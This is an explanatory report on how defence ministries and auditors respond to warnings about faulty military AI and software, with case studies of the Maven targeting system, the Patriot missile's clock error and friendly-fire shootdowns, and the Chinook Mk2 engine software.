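# How defence ministries and oversight bodies respond to suspected failures in military AI systems

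## Who receives a warning and who can act on it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance footage, steer drones, recommend targets and plan operations. Much of this software consists of decision-support systems, which sort data and recommend options while a person formally decides. The American military used a prominent one, the Maven Smart System made by the US company Palantir, in its 2026 war against Iran. The system combines radar signals, imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, ranks targets and suggests which unit should strike them, as Klare explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

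When a military AI system goes wrong in service, the first person to suspect it is often an operator, an analyst or a tester. That person rarely has the authority to stop others from using the system, and the officials who do may never have watched it run. A defence ministry's response therefore depends a good deal on how the suspicion reaches those officials, and on what outside bodies learn along the way.

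The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor, surveyed ten officials involved in building ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small and some of the projects were at an early stage, so these proportions may not hold for the Pentagon's other AI projects.

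### Warning and proof

A credible warning is a specific, checkable report of a possible fault from someone in a position to know, such as a tester, operator, analyst, auditor or supplier. "Since Tuesday's update the software has placed three friendly vehicles on the wrong side of the river" qualifies because someone else can check it, whereas "The software is unreliable" is too vague.

A fault is proven once engineers have reproduced it or traced it to a cause. A warning needs neither, and a credible one may turn out to be mistaken. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality". Under that definition, an operator's impression that something is wrong is enough to raise the question of a failure. The directive's list of possible causes includes coding errors, jamming, enemy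 decoys, human error and faulty interaction between people and machines.

The same definition adds that minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", not avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. A ministry that waits for proof keeps using a system that may be faulty, but halting the system at every warning may remove a defence on which its troops depend. Most disputes between those who warn and those who decide concern the period when a report is credible but unconfirmed.

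### Five steps, and who takes them

Suppose an analyst uses a model to identify missile launchers in drone footage. After the first snow, she sees it label fuel lorries as launchers. Handling the suspected fault requires five steps: noticing, recording, passing on, deciding and disclosing. The people and bodies involved have quite different powers.

| Who | What they can do about a suspected fault |
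|---|---|
| Operator or analyst | Notice and report it; stop relying on the output for the task at hand |
| Programme office: the officials who buy a system and answer for its cost, schedule and performance | Log the report, question the supplier, order a repair |
| Authorising official: the official who accepts a system's security risk | Permit or refuse its use on military networks |
| Commander | Restrict or stop its use in their own operations |
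| Minister (in the US, the secretary) | Suspend it across the armed forces; answer for it to the legislature |
| Internal watchdog, such as a US inspector general | Audit and investigate inside the ministry; in the US, also report to Congress |
| National auditor, such as GAO | Examine programmes from outside and publish recommendations |
| Legislature | Question ministers, control money, order disclosure by law |

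The analyst noticed the error because she could compare the label with something else, perhaps a photograph from the ground. A unit that takes its labels straight from the screen has no such check and depends on routine monitoring. For weapons, the directive requires the armed service that owns the system to watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees testing by typical users in realistic conditions, sets the standards for collecting data after fielding, when units start to use a system for real operations. The directive does not cover the analyst's software, because it applies only to weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that it therefore does not cover tools that analyse intelligence, generate target recommendations or rank courses of action for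 a commander.

A warning can easily be lost if nobody records it. A useful record gives the date, software version, input, conditions and output, so that someone else can repeat the test. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes a case at FEMA, the US disaster agency, which used a model to assess damage to buildings from aerial images. Officials found that the model had trouble telling different types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but did not document the problems. FEMA then kept the supplier on for another twelve months, and GAO was concerned that colleagues elsewhere who used the same contract after a later disaster might not know about the model's weaknesses. The example is civilian, but none of the four departments GAO examined, including the Pentagon, required officials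 to systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases.

The analyst's report would normally go from her unit up the chain of command and across to the programme office, which manages the contract and can question the supplier. The same office answers for the system's cost and schedule, which is one of several reasons why a report may go no further. If she hears nothing, she can turn to the inspector general or a member of the legislature. It can also be hard to know which office to contact. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, told a May 2025 hearing on the Pentagon's use of AI that the department often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what" (quoted in Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026).

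Once the report reaches someone with authority, the system can be kept in use, restricted, repaired or suspended. A commander can restrict it quickly, for instance by forbidding the use of launcher labels in snow unless a second source confirms them. The programme office and the supplier handle repairs, which take longer than the code change itself because the changed system must be tested again. For weapons, the directive requires tests after each change to check that critical safety features still work, and clear procedures for operators to switch functions off. Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before fielding, and new approval if their algorithms, missions or surroundings change substantially. A warning from the field does not by itself reopen that approval, and the directive sets no deadline for responding to such a warning.

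The authorising official can keep a system off a military network, but grants or refuses permission on security grounds. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) distinguishes this accreditation from capability evaluation, with which it is easily confused. Accreditation determines whether a program would bring a cybersecurity risk into the network that hosts it, while capability evaluation determines whether the program does what its supplier claims, under what conditions, and how it fails. The snow problem could therefore leave the accreditation unaffected, because a model that mistakes lorries for launchers may still be secure.

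Two groups need to know about a suspected fault. Other units that use the model need to know about the problem with snow before they act on its labels, and only the ministry can tell them all. The internal watchdog, the national auditor and the legislature need to know so that someone without a stake in the programme can check the ministry's decision. Even if the ministry repairs the fault well, outsiders cannot judge whether it acted in time unless it tells them. Britain's National Audit Office, Germany's Federal Court of Audit and Israel's State Comptroller have roughly the same role as GAO in the United States, though their legal powers differ.

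### Why AI makes a suspicion harder to settle

The analyst knows that the label is wrong but not why, and there are at least four possible explanations. The training images may have contained no snow. They may have contained plenty, but the model still learned to rely on outlines that snow blurs. The interface may have shown low-confidence and high-confidence labels in the same red box. Or the supplier may have built the tool to narrow down hours of footage, and the unit may have come to treat its labels as confirmation. Each explanation calls for a different remedy and usually makes a different person responsible, and everyone involved has some reason to prefer an explanation that makes someone else responsible.

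A single error is also weak evidence that a system that errs routinely has got worse. In evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with data as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Kane and Chaudhry. If Maven's accuracy fell from 60 to 50 per cent, an analyst would need to check about 150 identifications against the truth to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop, allowing a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm. Few people on a targeting shift can do that. By the time the analyst finished, the conditions that caused the drop, such as snow, might have passed, or the supplier might have changed the model.

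Testing before purchase does not solve the problem, because an AI system's performance varies with conditions and can decline over time, which is called model drift. Officials at the US standards institute, NIST, told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist because the systems are too varied and complex. Officials from several agencies said they needed to test continuously.

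The supplier may hold much of the evidence. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon relies on benchmarks that suppliers provide and lacks the means to run independent ones. The contract limits what a ministry can require of a supplier. Officials who ran the Maven programme told GAO that, to get new capabilities quickly, the department first funded it without well-defined requirements, and that they then could not hold suppliers to account for weekly deliverables. They have since begun to write performance measures into follow-on contracts. At FEMA, officials who had bought a planning tool through an existing contract could not require its supplier to test the tool after the award.

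Secrecy is a further obstacle. To show that the label is wrong, the analyst has to show the image, which may be secret, as may the location and purpose of the flight. Even the list of systems may be secret. GAO had to choose its Pentagon examples from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. Kane and Chaudhry claim that nobody, inside or outside the Maven programme, can say how many of its identifications in the Iran campaign were correct. Outsiders cannot verify what insiders know, and Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. It is easier to confirm that there is no public figure more recent than 2024.

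### Automation bias

Somebody has to notice a failure before anyone can be warned, and automation bias makes that less likely. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without enough checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, from errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. One of its examples, which involves no AI, is a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office that led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. Those who relied on the system found it easier to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves than that the software was wrong, despite substantial evidence that it was.

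Omission errors are the harder of the two kinds to catch because there is no wrong output to point to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies of aviation and of monitoring work with older automated systems found both kinds, and the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. People tend to make more of these errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

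It is less clear how far soldiers share the tendency. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point a target-identification task. The cadets then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Compared with 702 members of the public in nine countries, they trusted the algorithm more appropriately and showed less bias. This is somewhat reassuring, but the cadets were volunteers answering a survey that took a median of twelve minutes, and they were not in combat.

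People also sometimes trust a system too little. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. Researchers call such premature distrust of a machine "algorithm aversion". It matters for every warning, because a system reported as wrong may turn out to have been right.

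### Reading the cases

The cases from the United States, Britain, Israel and Germany differ in technology, law and decade. Six questions make them comparable:

1. Who knew of the possible fault?
2. Through which channel did they report it?
3. What did the people with authority decide?
4. How long did that take?
5. What forced the matter into the open?
6. What changed afterwards?

For the fourth question, it is most useful to count the time from the first specific report to the first decision about the system's use, because a repair may follow years later and a public admission later still. The answer to the fifth question may be a leak, an accident, an audit, a legal order or, occasionally, the ministry itself.

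The public record is a skewed sample of how ministries handle warnings. A warning that a programme office resolves within days produces no inquiry, hearing or news story. Even a considered decision to drop a system can leave little trace. In January 2023, the US Department of Veterans Affairs retired a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thinking. The tool had not yet gone into full use, and it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify the cost. Officials told GAO that they had documented no lessons from it, although the department had several related projects under way. Known cases therefore over-represent failures and countries where auditors, legislatures and journalists can get documents. They can show how a warning gets stuck but not how often, because nobody knows how many warnings ministries have handled quietly and well.

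The two oldest cases, the American Patriot missile system and the engine software of Britain's Chinook Mk2 helicopter, involve conventional software, with rules written by programmers rather than learned from data. Decades of inquiries have made much of the record public, so the cases are more useful for studying how institutions treat a warning than how an AI model fails.

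## The Patriot missile system, 1991 and 2003

The Patriot is a mobile air-defence system that the US company Raytheon makes for the US Army. A battery has a radar, eight launchers and a control station, where a crew follows the radar tracks on screens. The crew can approve each shot or let the computer fire unless they stop it. In both American wars against Iraq, the system failed in ways that someone had already noticed. In 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not fire at a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew.

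### The clock error

The Patriot's designers built it for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected it to move after a few hours in one place so that the enemy could not find it. In the Gulf War it stayed in place for days, guarding bases and cities against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that fly at about five times the speed of sound. Nobody had used it against Scuds before. The Army traced the failure at Dhahran to the way the computer handled time, and *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) confirmed this through GAO's own review of the program code.

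When the radar picks up something that moves like a Scud, the computer predicts where it will be a moment later. The radar then processes signals only from a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the object turns up inside the gate, the computer treats it as a confirmed Scud and the battery can fire. The computer discards everything outside the gate, so it finds no target if the gate is badly placed.

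To place the gate, the computer needs the object's velocity and the time of the last radar detection. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so it read 36,000 after an hour. For the prediction, the computer had to convert that count into seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. Binary arithmetic cannot express one tenth exactly, just as decimals cannot express one third exactly, because the digits never end (0.000110011001100…). The Patriot's computer, a 1970s design, kept only 24 bits, which left an error of about 0.000000095 of a second per tick.

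That is harmless for an hour or two, but the error grows with every tick after the computer starts. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times (100 × 3,600 × 10), and 3.6 million of these tiny errors add up to about 0.34 seconds. A Scud covers more than half a kilometre in that time. GAO calculated the effect for different running times:

| Hours of continuous running | Error in calculated time (seconds) | Approximate shift of the range gate (metres) |
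|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials told the auditors that a Patriot cannot track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50 per cent or more, which happens after about 20 hours. If 137 metres is half the gate, the whole gate is about 275 metres across, and after 100 hours it was off by two and a half times its own width. (The metres in the table imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At the slower speed that GAO gives elsewhere, the final shift would be nearer 575 metres, still far too much.)

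Turning the system off and on again set the clock back to zero and removed the error. It took 60 to 90 seconds.

### From the Israeli data to the strike

American commanders had portable recorders that could capture data on their Patriots' performance, but they chose not to connect them because they believed a recorder might shut the system down without warning. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February 1991 their data reached the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which was responsible for the software. The data showed that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of continuous running. This warning was highly credible because it came from users in the field, who gave the size of the shift, the conditions in which it occurred and a recording that engineers could check.

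Officials confirmed the loss of accuracy, wrote a correction and released it in a new version of the software on 16 February, five days after the data arrived. But they thought the Israeli experience was unusual, and assumed that other users were not running their Patriots for eight hours or more at a stretch. They never worked out how long a Patriot could run before it became useless against a Scud. The calculation is simple because the shift grows in proportion to time, so a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours becomes 50 per cent after 20 hours.

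On 21 February the office told Patriot users in a message that very long run times could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way. It did not define "very long". Officials later told GAO that they had seen no need for more detailed guidance because they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets.

By the evening of 25 February, Alpha Battery, which was protecting the air base at Dhahran, had been running for more than 100 hours, so its clock had been counting since about the day of the message, or earlier. An incoming Scud never appeared inside the gate, and the battery did not engage it. The Scud hit a barracks, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 97, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

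The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime. *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (The Seattle Times, 1991) describes Army documents that put the software tape's arrival in Saudi Arabia at 24 February. Both dates can be right if the tape then took two days to reach Dhahran.

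The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that the specialists did not prioritise the upgrade because they discounted the possibility of long running times, and he sees in this a gap between the system's developers and its users. That gap was real, but the dates give less support to his point about priority, since the office had a correction ready within five days and transport accounts for much of the delay that followed. The crews lacked an instruction to restart the system every eight hours. Sending one would have required no tape or aircraft, and following it would have left each battery without cover for about a minute and a half at a time. By comparison, installing a new software version, which the Army did six times during the conflict, meant shutting down for at least one to two hours.

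Even with a correct clock, a Patriot might still have failed to destroy the Scud. There was a long public dispute over how many Scuds the Patriots stopped in that war. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the technical side of that dispute.

Army investigators told the New York Times about the computer finding in May 1991, and the Army announced its results in mid-June. GAO began its own review that month at the request of a House subcommittee chairman, and released the report on 27 February 1992, a year and two days after the strike. By then the project office had run an endurance test to look for other faults that appear only after long use.

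### Automatic mode in a crowded sky

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Letting the computer run the battle made sense there, but the Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft of all kinds, where targets are much easier to misidentify. Hawley's early studies found the automatic logic too "brittle" for ordinary air threats, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode.

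Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an engagement, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against the Scuds in 1991. According to Hawley, the Army was very pleased with the Patriot after the war and came to rely on automatic mode more than it should have. The Army also used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Eight engagements succeeded, the ninth probably did, and no missile caused damage or loss of life. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30-day period, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

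At that ratio, even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms. If the software had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles over the campaign alongside the nine real ones, and almost a third of its missile alarms would have been wrong. The true error rate is not public. The board similarly pointed out that some 60 Patriot units were watching the same sky, so possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions and even a very rare failure could kill someone.

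### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Early on 23 March 2003 in Kuwait (late on 22 March by British military time), a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base at Ali Al Salem. As it began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's emissions. The crew of a nearby Patriot battery saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent a coded radio challenge, called IFF (identification friend or foe), which a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

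The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the RAF board of inquiry found many contributory factors. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and nothing in the cockpit alerted its crew. The return procedures did not take the Patriots' positions into account. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew contacted headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

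They had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler form of IFF that every coalition aircraft used. The board thought this made the accident more likely, though a transponder without power would presumably not have replied in that mode either.

Patriot crews were also trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. The board concluded that if this crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

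Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot responded by firing a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. Ding counts this as the third friendly-fire incident in 12 Patriot engagements. The Army excludes it and counts two in 11, or 18 per cent.

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted an extra check before any shot. They had batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the computers in automatic mode, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. About a week after the F-16 incident, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Ding explains that Patriot radars positioned close together could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. At battalion headquarters the tactical director, the officer supervising the batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director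 only wanted to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired once it was ready. The missile used its own seeker for the final approach and, with no ballistic missile to find, hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White.

The first restriction on the Patriot, which commanders imposed within days of a fatal error, kept a person in the firing chain but did not make clear what that person was deciding. The second was much stricter, as the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Because units often have no time to ask when a ballistic missile is incoming, Hawley thinks this in effect took the Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what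 harm the restriction might have done.

### What people knew before 2003

The Defense Science Board blamed three shortfalls. Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, had performed very poorly. Air-defence systems did not share what they detected, which could leave a battery "very much alone". And the Patriot's largely automatic way of operating, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board wrote that the IFF problem was "not exactly a surprise", since it had also occurred in many training exercises. Its members remained puzzled that nobody had ever gathered enough support to fix it properly.

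Ding attributes the Patriot's problems to the "waterfall" method the Army used to buy its software. Officials fix the requirements, the contractor designs and builds to them, and soldiers try the result only near the end, when it is too late and too expensive to change the basic design. The soldiers then have to cope with what they are given. This explanation fits much of the Patriot's history. Ding quotes Hawley as saying that an early interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and the Army fielded it anyway because it had already paid for it. The explanation fits the IFF problem less well. The board treated the identification of friendly aircraft as a weakness that went beyond the Patriot, and in the Tornado case the broken part was on the aircraft, so better software development at Raytheon would not have repaired it.

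Misclassification by the Patriot itself is a clearer case of a warning that had little effect. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had shown that the automatic logic sometimes put aircraft in the wrong category. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting systems to the people who use them.) Developers did not fully correct the fault in later software, and crew training and operating procedures did not cover it. Units continued to believe that a Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. Hawley writes that they either were not told about the fault or were told and little changed as a result.

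Hawley had raised a broader concern in 1992, while working on a command-and-control project at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence. He urged the people developing the system and its training to be careful with automatic mode, but "got nowhere". He put his argument into a paper that stayed unpublished until the laboratory issued a version of it as *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). After the shootdowns, he gave the old paper to the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A few days later, one of the inquiry's technical specialists told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

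Hawley is the only source for that story, but he did publish something similar at the time. In *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, a research note on work from 1992 and 1993, Hawley (1994) warned that operators who hand tasks to a computer lose track of the situation, are slow to notice abnormal events, and lose their skills. The Army institute that funded the work gave the note no primary distribution beyond a technical archive. Even a wide readership might not have changed much, because the note mostly sets out a research programme and identifies no particular fault in the Patriot. The operational tests did identify one, and their results came from the people responsible for looking for faults.

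According to Hawley, the Army did not act on either warning before the 2003 war. In 1984 it had told units not to use automatic mode, but after the 1991 war it chose to rely on that mode. The order to keep launchers on standby came after the Tornado crew had died.

### Whether the operators were to blame

Some Army leaders thought the crews were at fault. The Army's board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case because it judged there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, complained of operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". In 2004 he asked the research laboratory how to keep soldiers alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The British finding that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado can also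 be read as criticism of the crew for not waiting.

Yet the same inquiries found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed the rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause. To spare the Tornado, the crew would have had to go against their training while their screen showed a missile heading for them.

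Hawley's team took up Vane's question, first examining operators' vigilance and then going on to examine decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made over two decades. The team found automation bias and concluded that the organisation had encouraged it. Crews learned set routines and believed they were ready for combat because they performed those routines well. The Army then tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry had reached a similar view. Its report is classified, but Hawley quotes some unclassified phrases from it: the training emphasised "rote drills", and the Patriot was "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

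The case against the operators in the Tornado shootdown is weak. The F/A-18 shootdown is harder to judge. The director gave an order without knowing, or without remembering, what it would set off, and a director ought to know. Hawley calls the proposed reprimand unwarranted and the board's reasoning an example of hindsight bias. He may be right, but outsiders cannot see the evidence the board had in mind or how many seconds the director had to weigh it. They can see that commanders had set up a procedure in which preparing to fire and firing were the same act, and ran it with crews who had learned not to question the computer.

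The Army had taught crews to trust the system, but that only partly explains the loss of the Tornado. A sceptical crew would still have had only a minute to decide, with a poor radio link and no signal from the aircraft's transponder. Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have done much better with so little time and information. The RAF board, however, thought a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Crews also had reason to trust the system, which had just worked, or very probably worked, against nine ballistic missiles out of nine.

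The Patriot crew at Dhahran in 1991 could not see the clock error on their screens, and the officials who knew about it had not told them how many hours the system could safely run continuously.

### What changed and what did not

The British changes were mostly about aircraft. The officer who reviewed the RAF inquiry recommended an IFF check with a controlling authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way. In the United States, the Defense Science Board called for repairs to IFF, safe corridors for returning aircraft and more control for Patriot operators. Giving operators more control would require new software, displays and training.

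The Army did much of this. It wrote a software upgrade to address many of the faults seen in Iraq and added more checks before a Patriot fires. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006), a paper from the laboratory, set out how crews should learn to supervise an automated system. Instructors began to use situations like those of 2003 and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system is not always right.

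He was much less satisfied with the rest. In 2017 he wrote that training was not much longer than before and was still too short for such a complex job. Most of the new material had been added to the old courses. Routine Army postings still moved people on before they became truly proficient. When operational tests of new Patriot software departed from the script, crews still made the kind of mistakes that had killed people in 2003.

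Hawley questions the board's remedy, which was to give operators more control. Rules for such weapons have long required "positive human control", but he notes that nobody has clearly defined the phrase and that in practice it can mean little more than having someone sit at the console. He regards an automated system with a badly trained crew as fully automated. But he is no longer sure what training would be adequate, because people are very bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in when it is wrong. He would keep automatic mode, because a large missile attack would overwhelm a crew that tried to approve every shot. He wants crews to use hard cases to learn when they can trust it, which takes more time in the job than the Army was giving them.

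## Britain's Chinook Mk2 and its engine software, 1994 to the present

In the early evening of 2 June 1994, Royal Air Force Chinook helicopter ZD576 flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre, a headland in south-west Scotland. All 29 people on board died. Four were crew, and the other 25 were police officers, army officers and civil servants working on security in Northern Ireland. The helicopter was a Mk2, a new version in which software controlled the engines, and the Ministry of Defence's test centre had been unable to verify that software.

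Nobody has established why ZD576 crashed or shown that the software caused it. The public record contains much more about how the ministry handled its testers' doubts. John Hawley's warnings about the Patriot went largely unread, but the British testers had a formal channel to the officials buying the helicopter, who read their advice and followed part of it.

### Software between the pilot and the engine

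The Mk2's engines had a full authority digital engine control (FADEC), which puts software between the pilot and the flow of fuel, much as fly-by-wire systems do for an aeroplane's control surfaces (The Register, 2010). Sensors measure the engine's speed, and a computer sets the fuel to match. Too little fuel stops the engine, and too much makes it speed up out of control. The software runs in a primary "lane", and a backup lane takes over if the primary one fails.

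An early version of the software caused an engine runaway during a ground test in the United States in 1989. The system had already logged a problem with one speed sensor, as fault code E5, when testers disconnected the other to simulate damage from small-arms fire. With no signal from either sensor, the software should have held the fuel steady, but it added fuel as if the engines had slowed down. The rotors reached up to 140 per cent of their normal speed, causing millions of pounds of damage, according to Computer Weekly's *The Chinook accident in 1989*.

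The ministry sued Boeing, which made the helicopter, and Textron Lycoming, which made the engines. Defence minister Doug Henderson later told Parliament that the suppliers had redesigned the software before it went into the Mk2, so ZD576 carried a very different version (Hansard, 22 June 1999). His answer covers the 1989 fault, but not the concerns testers had in 1993 about the Mk2's own code.

### What the testers could not verify

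The testers worked at the Aircraft and Armament Experimental Establishment at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire. *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011) describes their place in the chain of approval. They reported to the project team in the ministry's procurement arm, which built the safety case. A senior official called the Controller Aircraft then issued a release that set limits on the aircraft's use, and an RAF officer, the Assistant Chief of the Air Staff, authorised squadrons to fly it. Boscombe Down could advise against a release but could not block one.

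In 1993 an outside contractor, EDS-Scicon, began checking the Mk2's engine software line by line, but gave up after reading 17.4 per cent of the primary lane and 19 per cent of the backup lane. It had found about 240 anomalies in the primary lane, 80 in the backup and another 150 in the documents meant to trace the code to its requirements, according to Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2's safety-critical backup system was faulty*. If the unread code had anomalies at the same rate, a full review would have found about 1,800 in the code alone. Anomalies are not necessarily dangerous, and many of these may have been only untidy programming, but there were so many that nobody could show by reading the code that it would always do what it should.

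EDS singled out one anomaly in the backup lane. The code used the address of a single byte of memory where it should have used the address of a word, a larger unit. It worked only because of an undocumented feature of the Intel processor. EDS was concerned that a change in how the chip was made could remove the feature, and the same code would then behave differently. Hawker Siddeley, which had written the software, gave an assurance that it behaved correctly, but EDS did not accept this. Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2* (2010) attributes to Boscombe Down an assessment that called the reliance on this feature "positively dangerous".

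The byte address was an ordinary, credible warning, because an engineer could check the line of code. The testers' main objection was that nobody could say how likely a failure was. This was harder to answer because, unlike the Israelis with the Patriot's clock, the testers had no particular failure to show the ministry, and the only full remedy was to rewrite the software.

### A release with restrictions

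When the project team drafted the release in 1993, Boscombe Down was unable to support it. The testers could not verify the software or adequately quantify what they considered its unpredictable performance, and wrote of an "unquantifiable risk". They also proposed ways to reduce the risk if the aircraft flew anyway:

- Crews should run extra checks before flight on the system that stops an engine from overspeeding.
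- The helicopter should weigh no more than 18 tonnes, against a design limit of 24.5, so that it could still land if one engine failed.
- Crews should land as soon as possible if an engine switched to its backup mode or behaved oddly.
- Crews should know that the "Engine Fail" warning could come on falsely, in which case it ought to go out after 12 seconds.

On 9 November 1993 the Controller Aircraft, Sir Donald Spiers, issued an interim release that made these recommendations binding. The RAF's authorisation soon followed, with essentially the same limits.

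The restrictions let the ministry say that it had listened, and they limited the damage a software fault could do, but they did not change the software. Computer Weekly's *Chinook ZD576* reports that Boscombe Down had recommended a rewrite, but the ministry did not order one before the crash. In evidence to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, Computer Weekly gave two reasons: a rewrite would have disrupted the fleet's upgrade timetable, and people at the highest level of the RAF thought the testers were exaggerating. For the second, it cited a memo of 6 June 1994, four days after the crash.

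Computer Weekly had investigated the case for years and was hardly neutral, but Philip and colleagues also describe a service under pressure. Upgraded helicopters were coming back late, too few were available, and the change from Mk1 to Mk2 was "fraught and to some degree chaotic". The RAF also had a strong reason to keep Chinooks flying. In Northern Ireland it had moved most troop journeys to helicopters in 1988, after a terrorist attack on an army bus. Grounding the Mk2 would have reduced the risk of a crash but might have put more soldiers back on the roads.

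### Testers on the ground, squadrons in the air

Boscombe Down stopped test flights of the Mk2 several times while the manufacturers dealt with technical questions. It stopped them again over the FADEC on 1 June 1994, the day before the crash, according to Computer Weekly's *Chinook crash*. On 2 June the testers wrote to the ministry's Chinook project manager under the heading "Current safety of continued HC2 trials flying" (HC2 is the RAF's name for the Mk2). Computer Weekly obtained the letter and printed it in 2009. A copy of *Chinook crash* shows that the letter refers to documents from August 1993, so the correspondence was at least nine months old. According to West Coast Today's *‘Meet us and listen’*, a 2026 High Court judgment records a message from Boscombe Down on 2 June, perhaps the same letter, stating "in strong terms that the HC2 should not be flown".

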